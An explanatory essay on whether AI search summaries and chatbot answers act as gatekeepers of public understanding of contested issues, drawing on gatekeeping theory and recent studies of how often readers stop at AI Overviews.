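# AI summaries as gatekeepers of public understanding of contested issues

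## How a news report becomes an AI summary

An AI summarizer uses a language model, a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text, to write a short version of longer sources. The summary appears above the sources or in place of them. Technology companies have built summarizers into search engines, web browsers, phones and chatbots. Someone who wants to know whether a new law is working may now read one machine-written paragraph, whereas a few years ago the same search led to a list of articles. Some researchers therefore describe AI summarizers as gatekeepers, a word that media scholars earlier applied to the editors who chose what reached the public. Readers need to know how summaries are made to judge that description, because facts and caveats can be lost at several points between the reporter's article and the reader's screen.

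### Where readers meet AI summaries

A single-article summary condenses one text. A reader with a news page open can ask the browser's built-in assistant for a short version. Chrome uses Google's Gemini model, Microsoft Edge uses Copilot, and Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, uses its own assistant. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected the three browsers' summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, 41,331 in all. Some publishers also print AI-written bullet points at the top of their own articles, where the newsroom can check the wording first.

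A notification summary is shorter still. News apps send alerts to a phone, and the phone's operating system shortens them or combines several into one line on the lock screen. The system summarizes the alert, which is already about as long as a headline, rather than the article. Apple introduced the feature on iPhones in 2024.

An AI answer replies to a question using several sources that the system itself has found. Google's AI answers on its search results page are called AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's count of more than 2 billion users worldwide in July 2025. It stresses that Overviews come with the default search page, whereas people choose to open a chatbot, and that many readers may not realize a machine wrote the text. Overviews have since spread to Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles.

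Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok also give AI answers. The user types a question, and the chatbot searches the web if it needs to and replies in continuous prose. The user can then ask follow-up questions. Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, works much the same way.

### Contested issues, and an invented example

A contested issue is a public question on which informed people disagree about the facts, the values, or both. Better evidence could in principle resolve a disagreement about facts, but people who agree on all the evidence can still disagree because they rank the outcomes differently. Most political questions involve both kinds of disagreement.

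The following case is invented, and so are the studies and groups in it. A newspaper publishes a 1,000-word report on whether a city's rent cap, a legal limit on rent increases, has reduced homebuilding. One research team found that building permits fell 12% after the cap took effect, and wrote that the cap "may" be to blame. The team counted only large buildings, and landlords paid for the study. Another team found no change. The reporter then interviewed three groups:

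- The landlords' association blames the cap for the fall in permits and wants the city to repeal it.
- The tenants' union wants to keep the cap, and argues that stable rents for people already living in the city matter more than some lost construction.
- A small builders' cooperative would keep the cap but exempt small new buildings.

Whether permits fell and whether the cap caused the fall are questions of fact. The two studies may not conflict, depending on which buildings the second team counted. Developers could have built fewer towers and more small houses. The landlords and the tenants also disagree about values. Even if both accepted the 12% figure, the union could still hold that the cap was justified.

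Companies have policies for contested questions, though fairly coarse ones. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025), AI Mode is meant to avoid appearing to take a position on a disputed topic. The policy does not separate questions of fact from questions of value. Neutrality suits a disagreement over what a city owes its tenants, but it suits a factual question less well when most of the evidence points one way. Google concedes that AI Mode may occasionally treat unlike things as equivalent. It also concedes the opposite risk, that an answer may lean toward one view when the vast majority of web pages take it.

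### The steps of production

Suppose a resident of the invented city types "did the rent cap reduce homebuilding" into Google. The software first determines whether to show an Overview. Google says the summary should add something to the ordinary results and its systems should have high confidence in its quality. The company does not publish the thresholds. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on only 13.7% of the trending searches they ran in March and April 2026. Google has also limited Overviews on breaking news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that, for searches from Britain about the Iran war, Google withheld Overviews from queries about the latest events but offered them for background questions. At least some breaking stories now seem to get one, since Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*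 describes a new row of original articles beneath the AI summary for topics including breaking news.

This step differs for the other products. A browser summary appears when the reader asks for it, and a notification summary appears when the phone's settings allow it. A chatbot nearly always replies, but it may or may not search the web first.

The next step is retrieval, in which a system searches for texts and picks the ones it will write from. A language model's training ends at some date, so the system has to look up anything that happened later. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on questions about same-day BBC reporting, all of it later than the models' training data. The chatbots' accuracy depended heavily on whether the search had found the right article.

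According to Google's current guide for website owners, Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from the search index and the model then writes from those pages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model also composes related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the guide's sample extra searches cover herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. For the rent cap, the extra searches might cover permit statistics, rent control in other cities, and the landlords' campaign. The newspaper's report would then be one of several texts the model uses, perhaps along with a press release from the landlords' association.

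Publishers have some control over whether Google's AI summaries use their pages. To be used, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short extract shown beside a search result's link. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google announced that it was also testing a switch that lets a site withdraw from its AI features entirely. A site that uses the switch gets no traffic from those features, but Google promises not to lower its ordinary search rankings for opting out.

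The system then chooses passages, since an AI answer rarely needs a whole page. Google's guide describes software that can find the relevant part of a page covering several topics. For the rent-cap question, that part is the paragraph with the 12% figure. If the reporter named the study's funder six paragraphs later, the model may never receive that sentence. A browser's summarizer can avoid this omission because it can work from the full text of the open page.

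Only now does the writing begin. The model produces new sentences, guided by the passages and by its maker's instructions. For AI Mode, Google has also used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to favor statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material backs up. A plausible summary of the invented report would read:

> Building permits fell 12% after the city capped rents, according to one study, though another found no change. Landlords blame the cap for the drop and want it repealed. Tenants' groups say it protects renters and should stay.

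The summary reduces the report from 1,000 words to 38. Each sentence has a basis in the report, but the summary leaves out the builders' cooperative and the word "may".

The system also attaches citations to an AI answer. Xu and colleagues describe the links in an Overview as part of its design, meant to let readers trace every claim to a page the system retrieved, but 11% of the claims they checked lacked support in the cited pages. In May 2026, Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported that Google was moving more links next to the sentences they support, which should make claims easier to check.

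The last step is display. Google puts the Overview above the ordinary results and hides the end of a long one behind a "Show more" button, where many people will not see it. A lock screen may have room for only the 12% figure.

### Which steps are new

Much of this process is older than language models. Search engines also rank pages, decide whether to show a snippet and pick the passage. News aggregators, which list headlines and extracts from many publishers with links to the full articles, also select and arrange information. According to Xia and colleagues, earlier intermediaries influenced which information people saw, while language models also alter the information by rewriting it before anyone sees it. AI answers also merge sources, so a single sentence may be based on three publishers' work.

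| Step | Snippet or aggregator | Single-article summary | Notification summary | AI Overview or chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to show it | Platform's software or editors | Reader asks | Phone settings | Google's software; a chatbot replies when asked |
| Retrieval | Yes | No, the page is already open | No, apps send the alerts | Yes, often through several searches |
| Choosing passages | Yes | From the whole article | From the alerts | From several pages |
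| Writing new sentences | No, the words are the publisher's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merging sources | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Links | One for each item | The article is on screen | Tap opens the app | Several, for the whole text or for single claims |

Journalists have always rewritten and merged agency reports and press releases. Now a platform's software does this at the moment of the search, usually with no editor reading the result. Copying the original wording is not always safer. The AI summary of the rent-cap report drops the "may" from the sentence about the 12% but mentions both studies, whereas a snippet might reproduce that sentence word for word and leave the reader unaware that a second study exists.

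### How many people get news this way

Few people go to a chatbot for news, but the number is growing. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford University, surveys news audiences around the world every year. Suzgun and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that 7% of news consumers, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots for news weekly. The institute's 2026 figures are 10% overall, 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest among people who already follow the news closely and among those at either political extreme, which is relevant to contested issues. Among users, 34% have the chatbot summarize news for them, and in Britain and Canada that is the most common use.

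The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, noted that the same survey showed no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. A survey later in the year did find a rise in the United States. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 15% of U.S. adults told the Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, that they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% said they never did. Both surveys may be right, because Pew's "at least sometimes" is a looser measure than weekly use.

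Far more people come across AI summaries while doing something else. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of U.S. adults in the same Pew survey saw such summaries at least sometimes. The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though Eddy notes that people may have become better at noticing them. Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, reports that seven in ten adults use search engines to get news at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true.

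Findings from outside the United States are similar. For its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the Reuters Institute surveyed people in nine countries, including Argentina, France and Japan. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of the respondents had seen or used AI answers in a search engine in the past week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% deliberately used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

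None of these surveys measures how many people read AI summaries of contested issues. Most of the searches behind the 57% and the 77% were presumably about recipes, ailments and football scores, and respondents cannot report an AI summary they did not recognize as one. The closest figure is from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which found that 8% of U.S. adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections, most of them to learn about candidates or issues. That figure does not cover people who searched for a candidate on Google and read the AI summary at the top of the results.

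## What gatekeeping means and how the argument about AI summaries runs

Gatekeeping means controlling what reaches an audience, so a large audience alone does not make a company a gatekeeper. The term comes from wartime research on food. In 1942 a team from the State University of Iowa interviewed housewives in a Midwestern town to find out why people ate what they ate. Kurt Lewin, the psychologist who wrote up the results, observed that once food was on the table, someone in the family usually ate it, so he needed to explain how it got there.

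### From the kitchen to the newsroom

Lewin's *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951) describes food as moving step by step through channels, such as the grocery store or the garden. Each step has a gate, where a gatekeeper lets the food through or keeps it out. In the Iowa families, the wife controlled every channel except the garden, which she usually shared with her husband. Lewin also described how a high price discouraged her from buying a piece of meat but, once she had bought it, made her careful not to waste it.

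Lewin wanted to change eating habits, and he concluded that any change had to go through the people who controlled the channels. He thought the same reasoning applied to university admissions, promotion at work and news items traveling through a group. He died in 1947, before he could develop the point about news. According to Shoemaker and Vos's *Gatekeeping Theory* (2009), the paper that apparently first linked gatekeeping to communication was published after his death.

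David Manning White, who had been Lewin's research assistant, took up the idea. For *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950) he studied a wire editor at a morning newspaper with a circulation of about 30,000. The editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, picked the paper's national and international stories from the news agencies' dispatches. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates kept every dispatch he rejected. At one o'clock each morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the pile and wrote on each item why he had rejected it, if he could remember.

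He printed about a tenth of what the agencies sent. Some of his notes were openly personal, such as "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides." When three agencies each sent him a cardinal's complaint about press coverage of a trial, he rejected it every time, twice as propaganda. He later admitted to disliking President Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer, though he said he ran stories about them anyway.

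White concluded that the selection of news was highly subjective, but his own counts only partly support him. Mr. Gates gave 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories, and 423 of them were that the story was not worth reporting. The other 910 mostly concerned space or timing, and "would use if space" appears 221 times. The mix of news he printed was also fairly close to the mix he received. Labor stories made up 5.5% of both and disasters 3.4% of both, although he cut human-interest stories from 35% to 23%. Gieber (1956) saw even less room for personal taste among the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin newspapers. Shoemaker and Vos quote his description of the editor as "caught in a strait jacket of mechanical details."

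Besides accepting and rejecting stories, Mr. Gates edited them and wrote their headlines. White mentioned this work but did not analyze it. Shoemaker and Vos give it more weight, comparing it to chopping vegetables and cooking steak before they reach the table. In their broader sense, gatekeeping means deciding which information reaches the public and in what form.

### Agenda-setting and framing

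Gatekeeping overlaps with agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. The term comes from *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), for which McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who were still undecided in the 1968 presidential election. They asked each voter what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying, and compared the answers with the coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis in major news items and in the voters' answers was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that a correlation did not prove their hypothesis. Editors may have been covering what already worried their readers.

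In *Framing*, Entman (1993) says that writers frame a subject when they select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. Entman's best-known example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which participants chose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% of participants chose the certain program. When other participants read about the same programs described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the certain program, only 22% chose it.

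Gatekeeping is something an intermediary does to information, whereas agenda-setting is an effect on the audience. In the invented rent-cap story, a summarizer that leaves out the small builders' cooperative is gatekeeping. If it presents the cap as a threat to construction and barely mentions the tenants the cap protects, it is also framing. Agenda-setting occurs if residents read such summaries for a month and begin to rank housing as the city's biggest problem.

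### Deciding what people see, and rewriting it

An ordinary search engine mainly controls what people see, for instance by putting a newspaper's report first or on the fourth page. An AI answer does that and also rewrites the material. A browser's summarizer does little more than rewrite the page, which includes choosing what to keep from it.

Rewriting is harder for a reader to notice than a missing source. A list of links shows the publishers' names, so someone who knows the local press can see that a newspaper is missing. But someone who reads "Building permits fell 12% after the city capped rents" can't tell that the researchers wrote that the cap "may" have caused the drop.

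A summarizer has less power than Mr. Gates in another respect. His readers could not retrieve a dispatch he had rejected, but readers of an AI summary can often open the article behind it. A summarizer therefore controls what people learn only to the extent that they rely on the summary.

### The argument

The case for calling AI companies gatekeepers has five premises:

1. Many people meet contested issues through AI summaries.
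2. They usually read no further.
3. The summaries differ systematically from the reporting.
4. The differences change what readers know or believe.
5. A few systems serve very many readers, so the differences do not cancel out.

Therefore, the argument concludes, the companies that operate these systems are gatekeepers of public understanding.

Premise 1 requires people to read the summaries as well as see them. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of U.S. adults said they ever read the summaries at the top of search results, and 30% said they did not. The 60% can include people who rarely read them, and the question was not about contested issues. Search records would disprove Premise 1 if they showed that AI summaries rarely appear for disputed questions, or that people who search for such questions skip the summaries.

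Premise 2 would fail if people who read summaries on contested topics regularly opened the articles afterwards. It would also be much weaker if they got the rest of the story elsewhere. Lewin noted that when one food channel closes, more food may come through another, as when families who cannot easily cook at home go to restaurants. Similarly, someone who reads three sentences on Google about the rent cap may hear landlords and tenants argue about it on local radio that evening.

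Any 38-word version of a 1,000-word report leaves things out, so premise 3 depends on the word "systematically." Random omissions would not support it. If human editors writing at the same length dropped the same things, the differences would be due to brevity rather than AI. Xia and colleagues did find that browser summaries consistently shifted toward milder and less partisan language. AI answers are harder to test, because a researcher has to compare them with all the reporting the system could have used.

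Even a consistent difference might not affect readers. Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee influence on its audience, since people interpret what they read through ideas they already hold. An experiment could test premise 4 by randomly assigning people to read either a summary or the original reporting. If both groups ended up with the same knowledge and beliefs, the premise would be false. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an influence, but the premise also requires that the influence come from how summaries differ from the reporting.

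Newspapers offer a precedent for premise 5. Whitney (1982) cites a study of 24 Iowa dailies that each relied on a single Associated Press wire for news from outside their area. The papers' ranking of topics by space nearly matched the wire's, with a coefficient of 0.915, where 1 means complete agreement. The many editors produced little variety because they all chose from the same supply. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a similar concentration in the few AI search engines that now settle what counts as "the answer." The premise would be false if different systems, or repeated runs of one system, erred in opposite directions. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that answers vary from run to run, but they could vary a good deal in wording and still omit the same viewpoint every time.

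The conclusion could survive in a weaker form if some premises failed. White called Mr. Gates a gatekeeper without measuring what his readers learned, so an AI company could be a gatekeeper in White's sense even if its summaries changed nobody's beliefs, though not a gatekeeper of public *understanding*. If the distortions canceled out across the population, the summaries would still misinform individual readers but would not shift the public as a whole toward one side.

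The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that the companies control how the summaries turn out. Without that assumption, its conclusion about companies doesn't follow from its premises about summaries.

### Hard cases

Lewin advised anyone studying a gate to first find the actual gatekeeper. For an AI summary, the gatekeeper may not be the company that runs the system.

A landlord who asks a chatbot to summarize only the case against the rent cap has knowingly chosen what to leave out. Wallace (2017), in *Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping*, counts individuals as gatekeepers when they publish or pass on news to an audience, so the landlord would become one by posting the summary in a neighborhood forum. Until then, the landlord is more like someone who skips half the newspaper. The chatbot's operator still has some control, because its software finds the sources and words the case.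 The operator has more control when the prompt is less explicit. For example, the question "Did the rent cap kill homebuilding?" assumes that homebuilding has collapsed, and the operator's training and instructions influence whether the chatbot accepts or corrects that assumption.

Gatekeeping best describes summaries that nobody asked for. With an AI Overview, the reader only types a question, and Google makes nearly every other decision. The Reuters Institute saw Google withhold Overviews in Britain from searches about the latest events, which is the kind of rule a news editor might make. Notification summaries are a more mixed case, since the news apps and the phone's maker share control.

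When a newspaper prints AI-written bullet points above its own article, the newspaper is the gatekeeper because it chose the story and can correct or delete the bullet points. The model's supplier could also matter if it served many newspapers. A study in the Columbia Journalism Review, based largely on interviews with 134 news workers between 2021 and 2023, found that most publishers outside the largest and richest got their AI tools from technology companies. If one supplier's model tended to drop qualifications, the effect could show up in dozens of newspapers, much as the Associated Press's choices did in Iowa.

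### Whether a gatekeeper must intend to select

Some makers say their systems have no editorial aim. Google News launched in 2002 with a notice that algorithms had generated the page "without human editors" (Moe, 2010, *Google introduces new feature*). Lombardi (2002, *GoogleNews*) responded on a mailing list for information architects by asking who had created the algorithms.

The notice suggests an objection to the whole argument. Gatekeeping means choosing, and software that ranks pages or predicts words has no opinion about what the public ought to know. Lewin gives the objection some support, because he wrote that "impartial rules" govern some gates and gatekeepers govern others, which makes the two look like alternatives. If a summarizer merely follows rules, perhaps it is not a gatekeeper.

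But people write the rules and can change them. A store manager's buying policy keeps a food off the shelves even if the manager never considers that food, and Shoemaker and Vos count both the manager and those who carry out the policy as gatekeepers. Google similarly sets the conditions under which an Overview appears. The human gatekeepers in the classic studies didn't always intend the patterns they produced, either. White thought an editor might limit what a community heard as fact without being "consciously aware of it." Gieber's editors mostly followed routine. Reese and Ballinger's *The roots of a sociology of news* describes Warren Breed's 1955 research on how news organizations socialize reporters to follow policy. If gatekeeping required a deliberate aim, much of this research would not have been about gatekeeping.

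Language models complicate the reply. Probably no engineer wrote a rule to delete "may" from sentences about building permits. If a model does this regularly, the tendency emerged in training, and the company may discover it only by testing the output.

Asking the model to explain itself is a poor substitute for such a test. Hossain and Ekdale (2026), in *ChatGPT as journalistic gatekeeper*, used a method close to White's. Every day for 60 days, they had ChatGPT summarize political news from the United States and Bangladesh, then asked it why it had used those sources. Its replies cited five main criteria, including relevance and credibility. For Bangladesh only, they also cited a balance of global and local sources. Mr. Gates also gave his reasons afterward, but he was recalling decisions he had made himself. ChatGPT's explanations are more generated text and may not describe how its search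 software picked the pages. The sources used in the summaries are better evidence, and they clearly favored American outlets.

An operator cannot foresee every sentence, but it can measure tendencies across thousands of summaries and then change the training, the instructions or the display. That makes it a gatekeeper if gatekeeping depends on control, as it also does in Laidlaw's (2010) *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*. Requiring control also keeps the term from covering everything that affects the news. A small phone screen limits what a notification can contain, but the gatekeeper is the company that decides what to put on it. An operator that had no way to detect or correct a tendency in its summaries would influence readers without being their gatekeeper in that respect.

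American courts have faced a related question about intention. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' curation of other people's posts as protected editorial judgment. In a concurring opinion quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human being still makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave the decisions to an AI tool. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, Illinois similarly argues in a lawsuit against TikTok that the platform's recommendations are not expressive because the algorithm is meant only to keep users engaged, whatever the subject. If Illinois is right, TikTok may have a weaker claim to free-speech protection, but it would still be a gatekeeper because it decides which videos people see.

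## Whether readers stop at the summary

Premise 2 is that people who read an AI summary usually read no further. Economists ask the related question of whether a summary is a substitute for the full article or a complement to it. Having a substitute makes people use less of the other product, as with butter and margarine, while having a complement makes them use more of it, as with printers and ink. The summary of the rent-cap report acts as a substitute when a resident gets an answer from it and closes the page, and as a complement when a resident reads it and then wants to know who paid for the study. Researchers can usually measure only the net effect across many people.

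Readers may also stop at the summary of a newspaper report they would never have opened anyway. Premise 2 could therefore be true even if AI had changed very little about how far people read.

### What news aggregators did to reading

Publishers feared losing readers to Google long before AI Overviews existed. They complained that people would skim the headlines and extracts on Google News and never visit the newspapers that had paid for the reporting. Several economists tested this by looking at what happened when an aggregator lost material or closed.

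Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, studied a contract dispute between Google and the Associated Press (AP). Google News carried AP articles on its own pages but stopped posting them for about seven weeks from December 23, 2009, while the two sides negotiated. Yahoo! News kept its AP articles throughout, so its users could serve as a comparison group.

After Google removed the articles, the odds that someone leaving Google News went to a news site, rather than some other kind of site, fell by 28% relative to people leaving Yahoo! News. The odds rose again once Google had fully restored the articles. The drop was mainly in visits to local outlets and to national ones with a reputation for quality. If the articles had been a substitute for newspapers' own coverage, removing them should have sent more readers to the newspapers. Chiou and Tucker concluded that a short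 agency report prompts some readers to look for more. Their example is a story about Michigan's economy, whose readers might go on to the *Detroit News*.

In December 2014 Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News. Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, compared Spanish news sites with sites in France and Italy, where Google News stayed open, and found that daily visits to the Spanish sites fell by between 8% and 14%. Athey, Mobius and Pal, in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared individual readers who had used Google News with similar readers who had not. After the closure, the former users read about 20% less news overall and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites, with small publishers losing the most. They also read less breaking news, less hard news and fewer stories that their favorite outlets covered poorly. Hard news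 includes most contested issues, so the aggregator seems to have widened people's reading on those issues.

From October 2014, Google News in Germany required publishers to opt in. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) reports that Calzada and Gil found weaker effects there, with a significant decline mainly among outlets that did not opt in.

Aggregators probably helped publishers because they made it easy to find stories from outlets a reader would not have thought to visit, and because they usually showed only a headline and a sentence or two, so anyone who wanted the full story had to click.

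### Why an AI answer may work differently

An AI answer removes the second reason. It is meant to tell readers enough that they don't need to click, although it also supplies links. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, describe this as a change from routing people's demand for information to fulfilling it. Readers' purposes often differ too, since people open an aggregator to browse the news, while someone who asks Google a question may be finished once they have an answer. Because an AI answer merges several sources, no single article is the obvious one to read next.

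The AP dispute is a reason for caution, however. Google News displayed a fairly large part of each AP article, and Chiou and Tucker still found that the articles led people to read more elsewhere. A substantial text does not always end a reader's interest, so measuring the effect of AI answers requires data on AI answers.

### What Pew's browsing records show

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of web browsing by 900 U.S. adults who had agreed to install tracking software for the Pew Research Center. In March 2025 they made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits.

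Most people therefore clicked nothing on the page, whether or not it had an Overview. But after roughly two-thirds of visits in both cases, they searched Google again or went to a site that was not among the results. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Google rejected these findings when Pew first published them in July 2025, objecting to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset," according to PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising. Part of the objection has merit. Chapekis and colleagues collected the result pages on April 10 and 11, after the month of browsing had ended, so some panelists may have seen a different page from the one in the data. But such random mismatches would tend to shrink the measured difference between the two groups of pages rather than create one.

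A more serious problem is that Google decides which searches get an Overview. Longer queries and those phrased as questions are more likely to get one. Someone who asks how many feet are in a mile will probably leave without clicking, whether or not an Overview appears. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of the queries and for each panelist's habits, and the differences remained. These adjustments can't account for what each person wanted to know, and the researchers make no claim about cause.

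### An experiment that hid the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw an Overview. They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension on their computers. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people took part for two weeks each. For 396 of them, the extension changed nothing. For 374, it removed every AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to Google's AI Mode. In the first two groups, more than 95% later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

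The extension recorded each Overview it removed, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches that showed an Overview in one group with searches that would have shown one in the other.

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) was revised in June 2026. PPC Land reports that in the revision, 41% of searches triggered an Overview. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for people who did not see it. No such click occurred in 73% of searches with the Overview and 54% without it. The paper gives the relative changes as 39.8% fewer clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches. These counts include clicks on links inside the Overviews, which Agarwal and Sen, in an article about the revised paper, say produced only about 8% of all clicks.

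Several checks support the result. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. After the two weeks, the researchers switched the participants who had kept the extension to the opposite group, and they said on Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the results were consistent. Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Moving an Overview down the page might restore some clicks, but the experiment did not test that, because Google chose the positions and the searches with a lower Overview may have been of a different kind.

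Participants did not seem to miss the Overviews. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Agarwal conceded on Seufert's podcast that the survey might have missed a small gain in convenience, because people answered it after two weeks and may have forgotten. But the survey could detect a large difference, since people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale.

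The AI Mode group also clicked less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 for people using ordinary Google. The 0.53 figure covers searches with and without Overviews. This comparison is weaker than the main one because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed may have been more willing than most to rely on AI.

### The arithmetic for 100 searches

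The experiment makes it possible to separate the people who stop at an Overview from those who stop because of it. At the revised rates, 100 searches that trigger an Overview would turn out as follows:

| Per 100 searches that trigger an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with no click to an outside site | 73 | 54 | 19 more |
| Searches with at least one click | 27 | 46 | 19 fewer |
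| Total clicks to outside sites | 37 | 62 | 25 fewer |

Premise 2 is true of most of these searches, since 73 of the 100 led to no other website. But 54 would have ended without a visit to another website even if there had been no Overview, so the Overview accounts for the other 19, or about a quarter of the 73.

The effect across all Google searches is smaller, because most searches in the experiment triggered no Overview. Out of 100 searches, 41 would trigger one. About 30 of those 41 would end without a click if Google showed the Overview, and about 22 if it did not. Per 100 searches, Overviews would therefore add about eight that end without a click, and outside websites would lose about ten clicks. In the April draft of the paper, people made an average of 98 searches in two weeks, so the loss would be roughly ten clicks per person over that period. The draft's direct count was lower,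 at 7.6 clicks per person.

These totals depend heavily on how often Google shows an Overview. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews appeared for 13.7% of trending searches. At that rate, and with the same effect on each search, Overviews would add fewer than three zero-click searches per hundred.

### Traffic to Wikipedia, publishers and Reddit

Participants in the experiment were active computer users who had agreed to let researchers track them, so they may not be typical. Website traffic gives some idea of whether the public behaves the same way.

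Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Wikipedia to estimate how Google's AI Overviews affect visits from search engines. Google made Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but only began introducing them in the European Union in early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers matched roughly half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, then compared monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. After May 2024, visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French. They estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

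These figures come from the October 2026 version, which replaces the earlier estimate of about 15% that Zhang and colleagues cite. The new figures probably understate the effect on a person who sees an Overview, because the data include readers outside the United States, other search engines and the many searches for which Google showed no Overview.

The estimate also assumes that traffic to the different editions would have moved in parallel if Google had not introduced Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated that a decline remains visible if drift unrelated to Overviews after May 2024 was up to 40% as large as the biggest change before it, or 35% in the French comparison. Larger drift could account for the whole decline, so the experiment is stronger evidence that Overviews reduce clicks.

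Evidence about news publishers is more limited. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of premium publishers by Digital Content Next, a trade association. In that survey, the median publisher's traffic from Google search was 10% lower during eight weeks of mid-2025 than a year earlier. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of Overviews from other causes, such as a quieter period for news.

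On Reddit, Overviews seem to have had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary Reddit communities with sexually explicit ones, which Google's policies keep out of Overviews. After Google expanded Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the explicit ones. The increase was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions, advice and personal experience as in those built around facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that readers can get a fact from the summary itself but have to visit Reddit for the discussion it points to. The difference between the two kinds of community largely disappeared after Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions without leaving the search page.

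A dispute over a rent cap involves facts and opinions, so some residents who read a summary might then visit a forum where tenants and landlords argue. But Zhang and colleagues counted comments, and more comments on Reddit do not mean more people read the newspaper's report. Reddit is also among the sources that Overviews cite most often, and few local newspapers could expect to be cited as much.

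### What people would otherwise have read

Defenders of AI summaries can reply that the realistic alternative is often a headline rather than an article, and much of the evidence supports them. Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, found that people share most links on Facebook without opening them. If people share stories after seeing only the headline, comparing an AI summary with the full 1,000-word report assumes that ordinary readers read more than they do.

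Facebook users come across links while scrolling, whereas people who search have already shown some interest in the subject. Agarwal and Sen's experiment therefore gives a better estimate of what searchers would do. When the extension hid the Overview, people clicked through to at least one site in 46 of 100 searches. In the other 54, they had only the headlines and snippets on the results page.

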